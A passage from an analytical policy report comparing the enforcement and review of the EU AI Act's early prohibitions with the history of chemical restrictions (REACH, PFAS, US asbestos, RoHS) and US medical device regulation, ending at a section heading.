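Sources disagree about when authorities could start enforcing the bans. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the date as 2 August 2025, when the Act's chapter on penalties began to apply. The Commission gave the same date in its February 2025 guidelines, writing that the rules on governance, enforcement and penalties would all start then.

The AI Act's enforcement rules on market surveillance, complaints and investigations, in Chapter IX, apply from 2 August 2026. That is the general application date in Article 113, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, and Chapter IX is not among the exceptions that start earlier. Those exceptions include Chapter VII on governance and Chapter XII on penalties, which apply from August 2025.

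For a year, the Act provided for fines but not for the inquiries that would normally come before them. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted at the time that the penalty rules only required member states to pass their own laws on penalties and other enforcement measures, and that without such laws it was unclear whether a regulator could enforce anything.

The European Commission has since adopted the later date. Its first review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), stated that the rules on enforcing them would apply only from 2 August 2026. The Commission confirmed this on 3 August 2026 in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

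The bans therefore appear to have gone through two stages before full enforcement. From February to August 2025, there were no fines or authorities. From August 2025 to August 2026, fines existed in law, but authorities lacked the Act's common powers to investigate. A member state that had passed its own enforcement law might have been able to act during the second stage. Authorities may also be able to punish breaches from that year now, because the fines already applied at the time, though no court has had the chance to confirm this in a case about an Article 5 fine.

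### How many countries had named an authority

The deadline for naming national authorities was 2 August 2025, six months after the bans began. The study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* searched government websites, parliamentary records and the press until 23 July 2025. It found that 13 of the 27 member states had not announced their authorities and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. Of the 14 states whose plans were public, two had only unofficial plans.

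The study found several causes for the delay. Administrative bodies in France reportedly struggled to agree on how to divide the work. Luxembourg's government had submitted a bill months before the deadline, but parliament was still reviewing it. In Germany, an early election slowed the work.

Progress remained slow after the deadline. Each country also has to name a single point of contact, the authority that deals with the public and with other countries. The Commission's list had eight of them in March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The April list still had eight, and the decisions of three, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, awaited final adoption. The entries for France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands were blank.

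These counts measure different things, since a government can announce a plan without passing a law, or appoint an authority without yet appearing on the Commission's list. But they all suggest that the designation of authorities was incomplete. In May 2026 the Commission wrote that countries were still designating their authorities, and in August it warned that effective enforcement would depend on countries completing this step and providing enough resources.

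Denmark was among the 14 countries with public plans in July 2025. But according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), its government still had not decided who would supervise the Act's transparency rules when they began to apply a year later. A bill had lapsed because of the March election, and the ministry hoped to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. A business association pointed out that companies could not put off complying until the next parliamentary year.

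Governments had to have authorities ready six months after the first bans took effect, but most authorities were not ready by then. This offers little support for the hope that early bans give governments a reason to build institutions sooner, although nobody can observe how slowly they would have moved without the bans.

### What the first review could learn

The AI Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether the list of bans needs changing. The Commission published its first review, COM(2026) 234, on 20 May 2026, drawing on the views of member states, a public consultation, and reports of incidents. The Commission would consider a new ban only if a practice undermined EU values or fundamental rights, no existing ban covered it, and other EU laws also left a gap.

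The Commission consulted member states at a meeting on the bans in May 2025, just over three months after the bans took effect. Most of those present saw no need to change the list, and nine confirmed this in writing. They explained that enforcement had not begun, they lacked practical experience and concrete cases, and there was little data to justify a revision, so they were asking for more time to assess the list.

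The consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and also covered the high-risk rules. It drew 547 responses, 409 of them from organisations, including 150 companies and 56 civil society organisations. Just over 10 per cent of respondents proposed further bans, such as one on emotion recognition in migration control. The Commission counted everyone who did not comment on the list of bans as considering it sufficient, so the consultation cannot show how many respondents were satisfied with the list.

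The Commission took its data on incidents from a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which contained 3,791 incidents reported between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. It sorted them by the part of the Act that might deal with them. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as copyright law, and about 10 per cent concerned regulated products such as medical devices and self-driving cars. The Commission set aside others because the transparency rules would probably address them or because the harm was hypothetical.

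The Commission looked more closely at about 30 per cent of the incidents, or roughly 1,140. It assessed about two thirds of these, some 760, against the bans, and the rest against the list of high-risk uses. Not all of the 760 were breaches, since some involved practices that the bans did not clearly cover but that seemed similarly harmful, and some reports contained too little information for any decision.

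The AI Act's early bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, because these systems do not manipulate the victims into doing anything. Legislators added bans on both in 2026. The Commission also flagged AI-assisted scams, which the existing bans may cover if the financial harm is significant.

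The incident data helped to identify a missing ban, but they could not show whether the existing bans worked. The OECD's database uses AI to gather reports from public sources, mostly the media. The reports are short and come from all over the world, and nobody has verified that they are complete. The Commission considered the data too limited to give precise shares, so it mostly wrote of "a substantial part" or "a small part".

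Media reports also favour visible harms, such as fake nude images of celebrities. An employee may never find out that his headset software scores his mood. A low count of emotion recognition cases could therefore mean that the ban works, that the practice is rare, or that no journalist has heard of it. Of the 17 months in the sample, 13 came before the bans applied, so most of the sample could not show their effect even if the reports were perfect.

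The Commission declined to propose a ban on emotion recognition in migration control because it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights. Such evidence could not have existed, because those rules had not started to apply.

The review recommends that national authorities use their enforcement experience to judge in future whether the bans are adequate. This is sensible, but it means that this information was not available until the authorities began enforcing the bans. Requiring companies to report complaints or test results from February 2025 would have given the Commission some information in the meantime.

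### Did firms and governments obey anyway?

Companies may obey an unenforced ban because they expect fines later, but their compliance is hard to observe. For example, a company that drops a plan for emotion recognition rarely announces it.

The best-known withdrawals came too early to be attributed to the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work. HireVue, an American firm that sells software for video job interviews, said in January 2021 that it would stop analysing applicants' faces. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire features meant to infer emotions from faces. Both companies had faced criticism over the science and ethics of such tools, and the Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not yet include the ban. Because some companies were already withdrawing such products, a decline after 2025 would not by itself show that the ban had worked.

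The Commission confirmed in its guidelines that people could sue over breaches of the bans in national courts from the start. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* that the Act contains no express right to damages. Anyone who sues therefore has to find a basis for compensation in national law. Without one, they bear the cost of a case mainly to make a practice stop. The Commission's first review does not mention any court cases under Article 5.

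About a year after the bans began, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action to enforce them. It noted that data protection authorities had already acted against some of the same practices under older data protection law. Authorities gained the AI Act's full powers only on 2 August 2026, and a contested investigation can take many months, so an absence of fines soon after that date would be weak evidence of how authorities will behave.

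A Hungarian law was an early test of whether the bans would constrain governments. Parliament passed it in March 2025, six weeks after the bans began to apply. It allowed police to prohibit Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who took part. Participants risked fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Civil liberties groups argued that this use of facial recognition broke the ban on real-time identification.

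The ban covers only "real-time" identification. Taking part in a forbidden march is a minor offence, and the exceptions to the ban cover only a list of serious crimes, so identifying marchers live would have been illegal. But the ban does not apply to police who record a march and identify people later. The Commission's guidelines contain a very similar example, in which police use camera footage and social media photographs to find the organiser of an unannounced protest. The Commission classes this use as high-risk, not forbidden, but doubts that it would meet the requirement of strict necessity in EU data protection law for the police.

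The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, to stop police from evading the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it sets no limit in minutes or hours. Hungary could argue that it compared still images afterwards, and its critics could reply that a system able to identify people during or soon after a march had the effect the ban was meant to prevent.

Budapest Pride went ahead on 28 June 2025 with a crowd that organisers put at well over 100,000, and the police later said they would not fine participants. It is hard to credit the AI Act for this, because the size of the crowd, the mayor's support and foreign attention are at least as likely to have mattered. On the day of the march, there was no fine for breaking the Act's ban, and the deadline for naming an authority to enforce it had not yet passed. Even with both in place, a Hungarian authority would have had to act against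 Hungarian police who were applying a law that the country's parliament had just passed.

The high-risk rules were the second layer of protection for this kind of case because they cover identification after the event, but they will not apply until December 2027. Until then, such identification carries few AI-specific duties, so the order of the rules gives police a reason to prefer it to live identification.

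### Bans in Texas and in American cities

Texas also regulates AI mainly through bans, but without the EU's long gap before enforcement. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully, or produce child sexual abuse material, among other aims. Government bodies may not use AI for social scoring. An earlier bill would have required impact assessments and other duties for high-risk systems, but legislators dropped most of these duties for private companies.

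Texas's attorney general enforces the law, so the state did not need to create or choose a regulator. The office can demand information about a system after receiving a complaint, including its training data and known limitations. It must give the company 60 days to fix the problem before suing. Fines range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. Individuals cannot sue under the law.

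Texas's bans are in one way harder to apply than the EU's because the attorney general has to prove intent, and a discriminatory effect alone is not enough to prove an intent to discriminate. The EU's ban on manipulation covers a system that has a manipulative effect even if its maker did not intend it. A Texas company that never tests its product for bias may also be legally safer than one that does, since test results could become evidence of what it knew. A legal requirement to test would remove that advantage.

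American cities have more years of experience with one kind of AI ban, on police use of facial recognition. San Francisco became the first large city to adopt one in May 2019, and others, including Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020. These bans apply to a few public agencies that the city controls, so they should be about as easy to enforce as any ban on AI.

Police officers found ways around city bans on facial recognition. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that police in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, had asked police forces without a ban to run searches for them. Austin's officers had received the results of at least 13 such searches since the city restricted the technology in 2020. In San Francisco, the newspaper found five requests, none of which had produced a match. These small numbers are a minimum, because they come from records that journalists obtained.

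Some bans on police use of facial recognition did not last. In 2021, Virginia largely barred local police from using it unless the legislature approved, but in 2022 the state allowed it again under conditions. New Orleans banned it in December 2020, but in July 2022, after a rise in murders, the city let police use it to look for suspects in violent crimes. At the same time, the council required the police to report their searches to it.

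In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that New Orleans police had for about two years received live alerts from a private network of cameras that scanned passers-by for wanted people. The city's rules allowed searches for particular suspects but not general scanning. The council learned little from the reporting requirement because it relied on the police to report on themselves, and they left the resulting arrests out of their reports.

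## What bans achieved in chemicals law before makers had to supply data

The AI Act's bans are too recent to show what a list of bans achieves over decades, but chemicals law has a longer record. Europe and the United States both began banning substances by name in 1976, when neither required companies to supply safety data on most of the chemicals they already sold. Europe introduced a general duty to supply data three decades later, and the US Congress gave its regulator better ways to demand data a decade after that. A narrower European law on electronics started with bans in 2006 and added conformity checks in 2013, which is the order closest to the AI Act's.

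### Europe's list of named substances

The European list of restricted substances began with Directive 76/769 (Council of the European Communities, *Council Directive 76/769/EEC of 27 July 1976*, 1976). The Commission had made two proposals for it, in July 1974 and April 1975 (Farmer, *Historical legislation*, 2012). *Restrictions on the marketing and use of certain dangerous substances and preparations*, a catalogue entry from the standards seller iTeh, lists the first substances as polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), polychlorinated terphenyls and vinyl chloride. Member states had 18 months to put the restrictions into national law.

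Even this short list mixed absolute bans with bans that allowed exceptions. Companies could not use vinyl chloride, a gas that causes liver cancer, as an aerosol propellant for any purpose. They could still put PCBs, which persist in the environment and build up in the body, into closed equipment such as transformers. Most of those uses did not end until 1986, when a further directive banned them.

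To add a substance, legislators had to pass an amending directive. The European Parliament and Council (1994) passed the 14th amendment in December 1994, and the 26th followed in June 2003. Eventually the Commission could take a shortcut for substances already on the list, updating the conditions on them with the help of a committee of national officials. In July 1999 it used this procedure to ban chrysotile, the last type of asbestos in common use, from 2005 at the latest. The AI Act has no such procedure for its list of bans.

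The list worked only for substances already known to be harmful, and nobody had checked most chemicals for harm. From September 1981, a company launching a new chemical had to test it and notify the authorities, but the 100,106 chemicals already on the market were exempt. In a 2001 white paper, the Commission estimated that companies sold about 30,000 of these in volumes above one tonne a year. National authorities had chosen some 140 for a full risk assessment and had to carry out the assessments themselves.

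This grandfathering discouraged manufacturers from switching to safer chemicals. A manufacturer that wanted to replace an old solvent with a safer new one had to pay for tests, but it could keep selling the old one without any. The list of bans did not correct this, because a chemical that nobody had tested was unlikely to end up on it.

### Registration in three stages

The EU adopted its REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) in December 2006. Its principle is "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply a file on its properties and hazards. The larger the volume, the more data the company must supply.

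REACH entered into force in June 2007, but companies had up to 11 years to register chemicals already on the market.

| Volume per company and year | Deadline for existing chemicals |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes or more, and some especially hazardous chemicals in smaller volumes | 30 November 2010 |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 31 May 2013 |
| 1 to 100 tonnes | 31 May 2018 |

Unlike the dates for high-risk AI, these three deadlines were not postponed. One likely reason is that laboratories already had internationally agreed methods for most of the tests, so companies did not have to wait for a committee to write them. By the last deadline, companies had registered about 21,500 chemicals. For the first time, ECHA had a file on nearly every substance sold in quantity, apart from groups that REACH exempts, such as polymers.

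Many of the files were poor. When a company registers a chemical, ECHA checks that the file is complete, but not that each study is adequate. In 2015 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported that more than half of the high-volume files it had screened fell short on at least one requirement. In 2018 ECHA examined 286 files in depth and found that about three quarters lacked important safety information. It had chosen files that looked weak, so the share among all files was probably lower. But a company that submitted an inadequate file in 2010 could have sold its chemical for years before anyone asked for more data.

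In the two-period example, the duty to supply data was valuable because the tests revealed the truth and the regulator then acted on it. Under REACH, neither is guaranteed. Companies pay for the tests and may lose a product if the results are bad, so they have little reason to look hard for problems, and ECHA needs enough scientists to notice when they don't.

The data also had no clear effect on the number of restrictions. The old list had 58 numbered entries when REACH took it over in June 2009, or about 1.8 for each year since 1976. By the end of 2025 the numbering had just passed 80, an increase of about 1.5 a year. These counts are crude, because one entry may cover a single solvent and another hundreds of carcinogens. Some newer entries are very broad, including the one on microplastics from 2023, and the easiest cases were probably on the list before REACH began. Still, there was no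 surge in new restrictions after 2010 of the kind a supporter of data duties might have expected.

Registration can also reduce harm in ways that the number of bans doesn't measure. Some companies stop selling a chemical because it isn't worth the cost of the tests, and customers learn more about the hazards of what they buy.

### The attempt to restrict all PFAS at once

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), or "forever chemicals", are synthetic chemicals that break down extremely slowly. Companies use them in many products, such as rainwear, frying pans, medical devices and semiconductors. In *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)* (2026), the European Court of Auditors estimated that about 10,000 exist and that companies make and use more than 1,400 of them.

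The auditors noted that the EU was among the first to restrict any PFAS. A directive of December 2006 added a single group, the perfluorooctane sulfonates, to the old list. But the auditors also found that, eight years after the last registration deadline, EU law had not produced enough information to assess the hazards of most PFAS, and that "no data, no market" had remained largely theoretical for these chemicals.

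A restriction on one PFAS takes five years on average, according to the European Court of Auditors. Companies then often replace the banned substance with another PFAS, which may turn out to be harmful too. Regulators who restrict PFAS one at a time may never catch up with the replacements.

Five countries therefore proposed to restrict the whole PFAS group, with exceptions for particular uses. They announced the plan in July 2021 and submitted it in 2023. It covers around 14,000 chemicals, according to *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. The group is defined by chemical structure, and the main argument for the ban is that all these substances, or what they break down into, persist in the environment. A regulator therefore does not need a separate toxicity file on each substance to apply the ban.

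This removed one need for data but created another, because ECHA's committees had to find out how each industry uses PFAS and whether it has alternatives before they could decide on exceptions. Under REACH, the committees should finish about 12 months after the public consultation starts. It opened on 22 March 2023, and the committee on socio-economic analysis adopted its final opinion almost 44 months later, on 19 November 2026. *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026), an article by the regulatory consultancy Blue Frog Scientific, puts the formal evaluation at nearly five and a half years, counting from the 2021 announcement.

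The committees support a ban with specific exceptions, but it is not yet law. Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados “químicos eternos”* (2026) made clear that a proposal is due in 2027, although Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reported that the legislation itself was planned for early that year. The Commission must draft the restriction, and the member states must then vote on it in a committee, as JD Supra's *RAC Adopts Opinion on Proposed REACH Restriction Proposal for PFAS* explains. Companies would get time to adapt.

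According to CMS, ECHA's risk committee recommended that companies benefiting from an exception should have to draw up plans for managing PFAS at each site and report their emissions to ECHA. This comes close to combining a ban with a duty to supply data. The regulator would learn most about the uses it had decided to tolerate, which it will have to reconsider. Among the AI Act's first bans, only the one on real-time identification comes with a comparable reporting duty.

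The broad proposal has delayed other work. The European Court of Auditors found that nobody has started a new EU procedure against an individual PFAS since the five countries submitted the proposal. The delays go beyond PFAS. EEB's *Europe’s bold chemical safety drive is on ice* reports that a review by two environmental groups found nearly two thirds of the 22 files on the EU's roadmap of planned restrictions effectively frozen. Both groups campaign for stricter rules, but the slow progress on PFAS is consistent with their account.

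Enforcement is weak even where restrictions exist. A third of the 27 member states carried out no targeted checks on PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025, according to the auditors' survey of national authorities, even though the EU had both an older list of bans and a large database.

### Why the American asbestos ban failed

The US Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in October 1976, three months after Europe adopted its directive. The act singled out one group of chemicals, PCBs, and required companies to stop making them by January 1979 and stop distributing them by July 1979, with some exceptions. Because Congress had already decided that PCBs were dangerous, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not have to prove it.

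Monsanto's own decisions account for part of the success of the PCB ban, which is often called the Act's main achievement. The company, the only large American manufacturer of PCBs, had restricted its sales in the early 1970s after scientists found the chemicals in wildlife, and it stopped production in 1977. The legal deadline made its exit permanent and kept others from taking its place, but did not have to shut down a growing industry.

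For all other chemicals, the EPA had to make a case for each one. About 62,000 were already on the market and could stay there without new tests. Before the EPA could order a company to test a chemical, it usually had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to large amounts of it. According to Congress's audit office, the agency had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 by 2005.

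Asbestos should have been easy to ban, since doctors had known for decades that its fibres cause lung disease and cancer. The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering action, and a panel reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989 the agency banned most products containing asbestos, in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, and would cost $450 million to $800 million.

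Two years later, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit sent the rule back to the agency. The judges didn't dispute that asbestos is toxic. They objected mainly that the EPA had not shown a ban was the "least burdensome" measure that would reduce the risk to a reasonable level, as the Act required. Congress had listed the possible measures in order of burden, with a total ban as the heaviest, so the EPA had to show that none of the lighter measures, such as warning labels or limits on use, would be adequate.

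The EPA had compared only two situations, one with no further regulation under the Act and one with no asbestos production. It had considered five versions of the ban, but these differed only in when they would start. The judges wanted the agency to estimate the costs and benefits of the measures in between, which it had not done because it believed that no level of exposure was safe.

The judges also criticised the EPA's cost-benefit calculations. The agency had counted lives saved only until 2000, although asbestos diseases can take decades to develop, and had treated all later benefits as an unquantified extra. It expected the ban on asbestos pipes to save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life. Its figures for the whole ban work out at roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. A broad ban could therefore be challenged over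 the parts that cost the most per life saved.

The Fifth Circuit also objected to how the EPA had dealt with substitutes. Some products had none, and the EPA argued that a ban would encourage companies to invent them. The court accepted that bans can lead to innovation but required a stronger justification for banning products without substitutes. Other products had substitutes that were known carcinogens, and the EPA had declined to assess the harm these might do. The court concluded that the agency could not even prove that its ban would make workplaces safer.

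Part of the ban survived. The judges held that the EPA could ban products that companies had stopped making. In a request published in the Environmental Law Reporter (1992), the agency then asked them to clarify what this meant for the first stage of the ban, which covered any new uses and products such as asbestos clothing and floor tiles. The ban remained for new uses and a few kinds of discontinued product, such as flooring felt, but companies could go on selling asbestos brake linings and cement pipes.

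This is an extreme case of a ban that passes because it costs nobody much. The surviving part had some use, since it prevented companies from reviving old products or introducing new ones, but it did nothing about the products workers were exposed to in 1991.

The ruling affected far more than asbestos. Rothschild (2024), in the Harvard Environmental Law Review, writes that the Act was long considered a dead letter after the EPA's defeat. The agency had spent ten years on one of the best-studied carcinogens and still failed to secure a ban, so it had little hope of banning a chemical on which it had hardly any data.

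Europe had far less trouble restricting asbestos. It had done so in steps since 1983, and its legislators did not have to prove in court that every lighter measure would fail. This difference in the burden of proof probably mattered more than the order of the rules. Both systems began with bans on a few named substances and no general duty on makers to supply data, yet the EU's ban on chrysotile applied 19 years before the American one.

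### What changed in 2016, and the bans of 2024

Congress rewrote the Act in June 2016 with support from both parties. It removed the "least burdensome" test and told the EPA to decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering costs. The agency now considers costs only when it chooses a remedy. The EPA can also order companies to test a chemical without first showing that it may be dangerous, if the agency needs the data to set priorities or assess risks.

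The new law also set deadlines. The EPA had to start with ten chemicals and have at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way within three and a half years. It has three years for each evaluation, with a possible six-month extension. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it normally has two more years to issue a final rule. The whole process should therefore take five to six years, close to the average for a PFAS restriction in Europe, plus any extension for the rule.

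The EPA finished most of the first ten evaluations late and did not issue its first major bans under the new procedure until 2024.

| Chemical | Final rule published | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chrysotile asbestos | March 2024 | Bans the remaining known uses, with up to 12 years for some chlorine plants to switch |
| Methylene chloride, a paint stripper and solvent | May 2024 | Bans consumer uses and most industrial ones, with workplace limits for the rest |
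| Trichloroethylene, a degreaser | December 2024 | Bans all uses, some after long exemptions |
| Perchloroethylene, a solvent | December 2024 | Bans consumer uses and phases out dry cleaning over ten years |

The asbestos ban came 45 years after the EPA first announced that it was considering action. By then the market had shrunk to a few uses, mainly filters in chlorine plants and certain gaskets and brakes. Lawsuits and customers' fear of the material had ended many of the uses that the 1989 ban was meant to end, though more slowly and after many more people had been exposed.

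These bans are not entirely secure. Industry groups challenged the asbestos rule, and the case went to the Fifth Circuit, which had rejected the first ban. In June 2025, under a new administration, the EPA told the court it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped this plan within weeks and left the ban in place. In 2025 it also repeatedly postponed the conditions companies must meet to use the exemptions for trichloroethylene.

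Congress also changed the burden of proof and the deadlines in the reform, so the reform does not prove that better data lead to bans. The agency already had plenty of data on asbestos, and the obstacle was the legal test. Requiring makers to supply data from 1976 would probably not have saved the ban unless it had also produced the missing comparison with lighter measures.

### RoHS: electronics bans first, technical files later

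The EU's RoHS rules, which restrict hazardous substances in electrical and electronic equipment, began with a directive of January 2003. From 1 July 2006, companies could no longer put new equipment on the market if any uniform material in it contained, by weight, more than 0.01 per cent cadmium or more than 0.1 per cent lead, mercury, hexavalent chromium or either of two groups of flame retardants.

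Manufacturers did not have to compile a technical file or declare that a product complied until a second directive required it from 2 January 2013, six and a half years after the bans. The corresponding gap in the AI Act is 34 months for listed high-risk uses.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2008), prepared for the second directive, estimates that the bans alone would eventually keep 89,800 tonnes of lead and 4,300 tonnes of cadmium out of waste, assuming compliant products replaced all the equipment in use. Manufacturers around the world did change their solder. Companies in one survey put the average cost at 1.9 per cent of turnover, which they would hardly have paid if they had planned to ignore the law.

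Some companies prepared for a ban that did not yet apply to them. The first directive left out medical devices and monitoring instruments, but their makers increasingly used lead-free solder because they expected the EU to include them. The Commission warned that this progress might fade, and some lead solder might return, if the EU did not extend the ban to these products. This is better evidence that a future ban deters companies than any yet available for AI.

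Compliance was still far from complete. In one member state, up to 44 per cent of the equipment that inspectors checked did not fully comply. The assessment's summary attributes this figure to "Member States checks", but the main text attributes it to a single country. Ten countries had reported inspection campaigns, each covering fewer than 100 products or companies. Most had not published their results, and very few products had been withdrawn. The Commission admitted that it could not estimate the share of illegal products across Europe or tell whether it was rising or falling.

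Enforcement had begun only in 2007, although member states had been required to pass national laws by August 2004. Authorities also disagreed about how a company should show that a product was free of lead. Some countries each specified their own method, while others specified none. Officials from several countries met informally and wrote a non-binding guide for companies and inspectors.

The list of banned substances was also harder to revise because manufacturers did not have to supply data. The first directive did not require them to, nor did it require member states to report on enforcement, and most countries had not introduced such duties themselves. When the Commission's consultants asked companies about costs, 36 replied over two rounds, and only 20 of them tried to give a full picture. Other consultants looked for further substances to ban and received very limited information on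 how much of each substance manufacturers used. The Commission identified candidates but did not propose banning any of them, because it did not know enough about the substitutes.

In the first review of the AI Act's bans, member states asked for more time because of a similar lack of data. RoHS had applied for over two years when it was assessed, so more time alone might not have helped.

Exemptions also caused problems. A company could ask for one if it had no practical alternative to a banned substance, but the procedure could take longer than developing the product. In 2005 the Commission exempted the flame retardant decaBDE altogether. The EU's Court of Justice annulled this decision in April 2008, partly because the risk assessment behind it had not examined possible substitutes. Manufacturers then had until the end of June to stop using decaBDE.

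For the second directive, the European Commission recommended that manufacturers check their own products rather than pay an outside body to do so. Since 2013 they have had to keep a technical file and attach the CE mark, by which they declare that a product meets EU requirements. A harmonised standard on how to compile the file was ready before the duty began. It only had to cover what evidence companies should collect from their suppliers, because the bans had already settled what counted as safe.

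The files give inspectors somewhere to start, but illegal products are still sold. In December 2023 ECHA's enforcement forum reported on checks of more than 2,400 consumer products in Europe. Of the electrical devices, such as chargers and headphones, 52 per cent broke the limits on hazardous substances, most often because of lead in the solder. Manufacturers and importers can therefore attach a CE mark to products that fail a simple test. The figure does not show that compliance has worsened since 2008, because inspectors look for suspicious products and the two samples are not comparable.

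### Where the comparison with AI fails

RoHS could work without technical files because lead is the same substance in every product and every year, and is easy to test for. An inspector with a handheld X-ray device can get a rough reading from a circuit board within a minute, and a laboratory can confirm it. The result doesn't depend on what the manufacturer intended or who the buyer is.

An inspector cannot find emotion recognition in a headset this way. Whether the software is legal depends on how the employer uses it, so the inspector needs documents, access to the system and someone who can explain it. Bans on AI practices therefore depend more on technical files than bans on substances do. But the providers and employers covered by the AI Act's bans may have no duty to prepare such a file, because a forbidden system never goes through the conformity check.

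AI systems also have no equivalent of a chemical's registration number, and regulators have no clear line for deciding when a system counts as new. A chemical company that changes a molecule has made a new substance, which it may have to register before selling more than a tonne of it. A company can update an AI model overnight, so the version that an authority tested may no longer be the one in use.

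REACH could stage its deadlines by tonnage because volume is easy to measure and gives a rough idea of how many people might be exposed to a chemical. Volume also tends to change slowly, since more production needs more factories. Software can go from a few test users to millions within weeks. If a regulator started with the most widely used AI systems and gave small ones eight more years, as REACH did for low-volume chemicals, a small system could become the largest long before its deadline.

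The comparison between chemicals and AI is stronger on the problem of defining what is banned. Companies that replace one PFAS with a closely related one are much like a vendor that stops selling "emotion recognition" and offers "engagement analysis" instead. In both cases a narrow definition is easy to evade, while a broad one covers many legitimate uses that the regulator must then sort out. Even under the RoHS limits, where everyone agreed on what lead was, there were arguments about what counts as a uniform material.

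The speed of revision is harder to transfer to AI. Taking five years to restrict a chemical that will stay in the soil for centuries is slow, but the regulator at least knows that the substance will not change in that time. A regulator that had begun a five-year study of AI chatbots on the day ChatGPT launched would still have almost a year to go at the end of 2026, and most of its evidence would concern models that few people still use.

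## How medical device duties wait on assessors and evidence

Medical device law mostly took the opposite order to chemical regulators, who banned a few substances first and demanded safety data decades later. Since 1976 American manufacturers have had to notify the government before selling many kinds of new device, and to prove that the riskiest ones are safe and effective. In that time the regulator has banned only three kinds of device. The EU also puts checks before bans, but relies on notified bodies where the United States uses a government agency. In both places, the most demanding duties took effect years or decades later than legislators had planned.

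### Three classes and two routes to market

Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in May 1976, after an intrauterine contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield had injured thousands of women. Until then the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could generally act against a dangerous device only once it was on sale. The new law required the agency to sort every type of device into one of three classes, a job that took until 1988.

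Class I covers simple products such as bandages, whose makers mainly have to register, manufacture carefully and label honestly. Class II covers moderate-risk devices such as powered wheelchairs. Congress wanted the FDA to write a performance standard for each type of Class II device, but the procedure was so slow that the agency completed hardly any. In 1990 Congress let the FDA use other measures instead, such as guidelines and patient registries. Late technical standards have also delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules.

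Class III covers devices that keep people alive, many implants, and other products that could cause serious harm. To get the full approval they need, makers must submit scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device is reasonably safe and effective.

The easier route is clearance by similarity, known as 510(k) after a section of the statute. A manufacturer notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling and names an older device that is legally on the market. It must show that the new device has the same intended use and that any technical differences don't raise new questions of safety. The older device may itself have been cleared for resembling a still older one. After several such steps, a product can differ a good deal from anything sold in 1976 without having been tested in patients.

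Full approval of a medical device takes the FDA far more work than clearance. In 1996 the US Supreme Court cited averages of 1,200 hours of review for an approval and 20 hours for a clearance.

The US FDA has authorised well over a thousand devices that contain AI, nearly all through the easier route of clearance or a related procedure for new low-risk types. Since December 2022 it has also been able to authorise a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance. The manufacturer then needn't file again for each update that follows the plan, which partly solves the problem of software that changes too often for a new filing each time.

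### High-risk devices that stayed on the easier route

If Congress had demanded full approval for every Class III device in 1976, hospitals would have lost products that doctors used daily. Congress therefore let the types already on sale stay on the market until the FDA formally called for evidence on each one. Until then, new products could also enter the market by showing that they resembled the old ones.

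This exemption was more generous than the AI Act's grandfathering because it also covered competitors' new products. A company could launch a new implant in 2005 under an exemption meant for the implants of 1976.

In 1990 Congress told the FDA to decide by December 1995 which of these types belonged in Class III, and then to set a schedule for requiring evidence. The agency missed that deadline by years. In January 2009 Congress's audit office reported that the FDA had handled 342 applications for Class III devices through the easier route between 2003 and 2007 and cleared 228 of them. Twenty types could still use that route in October 2008.

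Metal-on-metal artificial hips, in which a metal ball moves in a metal socket, were one of those types. The manufacturer DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after it had sold about 93,000 worldwide and registry data had shown that roughly one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. The FDA had cleared the American version. It required full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements in February 2016, after manufacturers had largely stopped selling them.

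Congress simplified the procedure in 2012, and the FDA dealt with most of the remaining types over the next few years. It did not deal with devices that send a weak current through the head to treat anxiety, insomnia or depression until December 2019, 43 years after the law passed and 24 years after the deadline.

Scientists already knew how to run a trial of an artificial hip in 1980, so technology explains little of the delay. Each time the agency called for evidence, it faced a contested rulemaking and then many reviews of 1,200 hours each. If it did nothing, every product stayed on sale and no company complained. Patients bore the consequences, but few of them knew which regulatory route their implant had taken.

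### Three bans in fifty years

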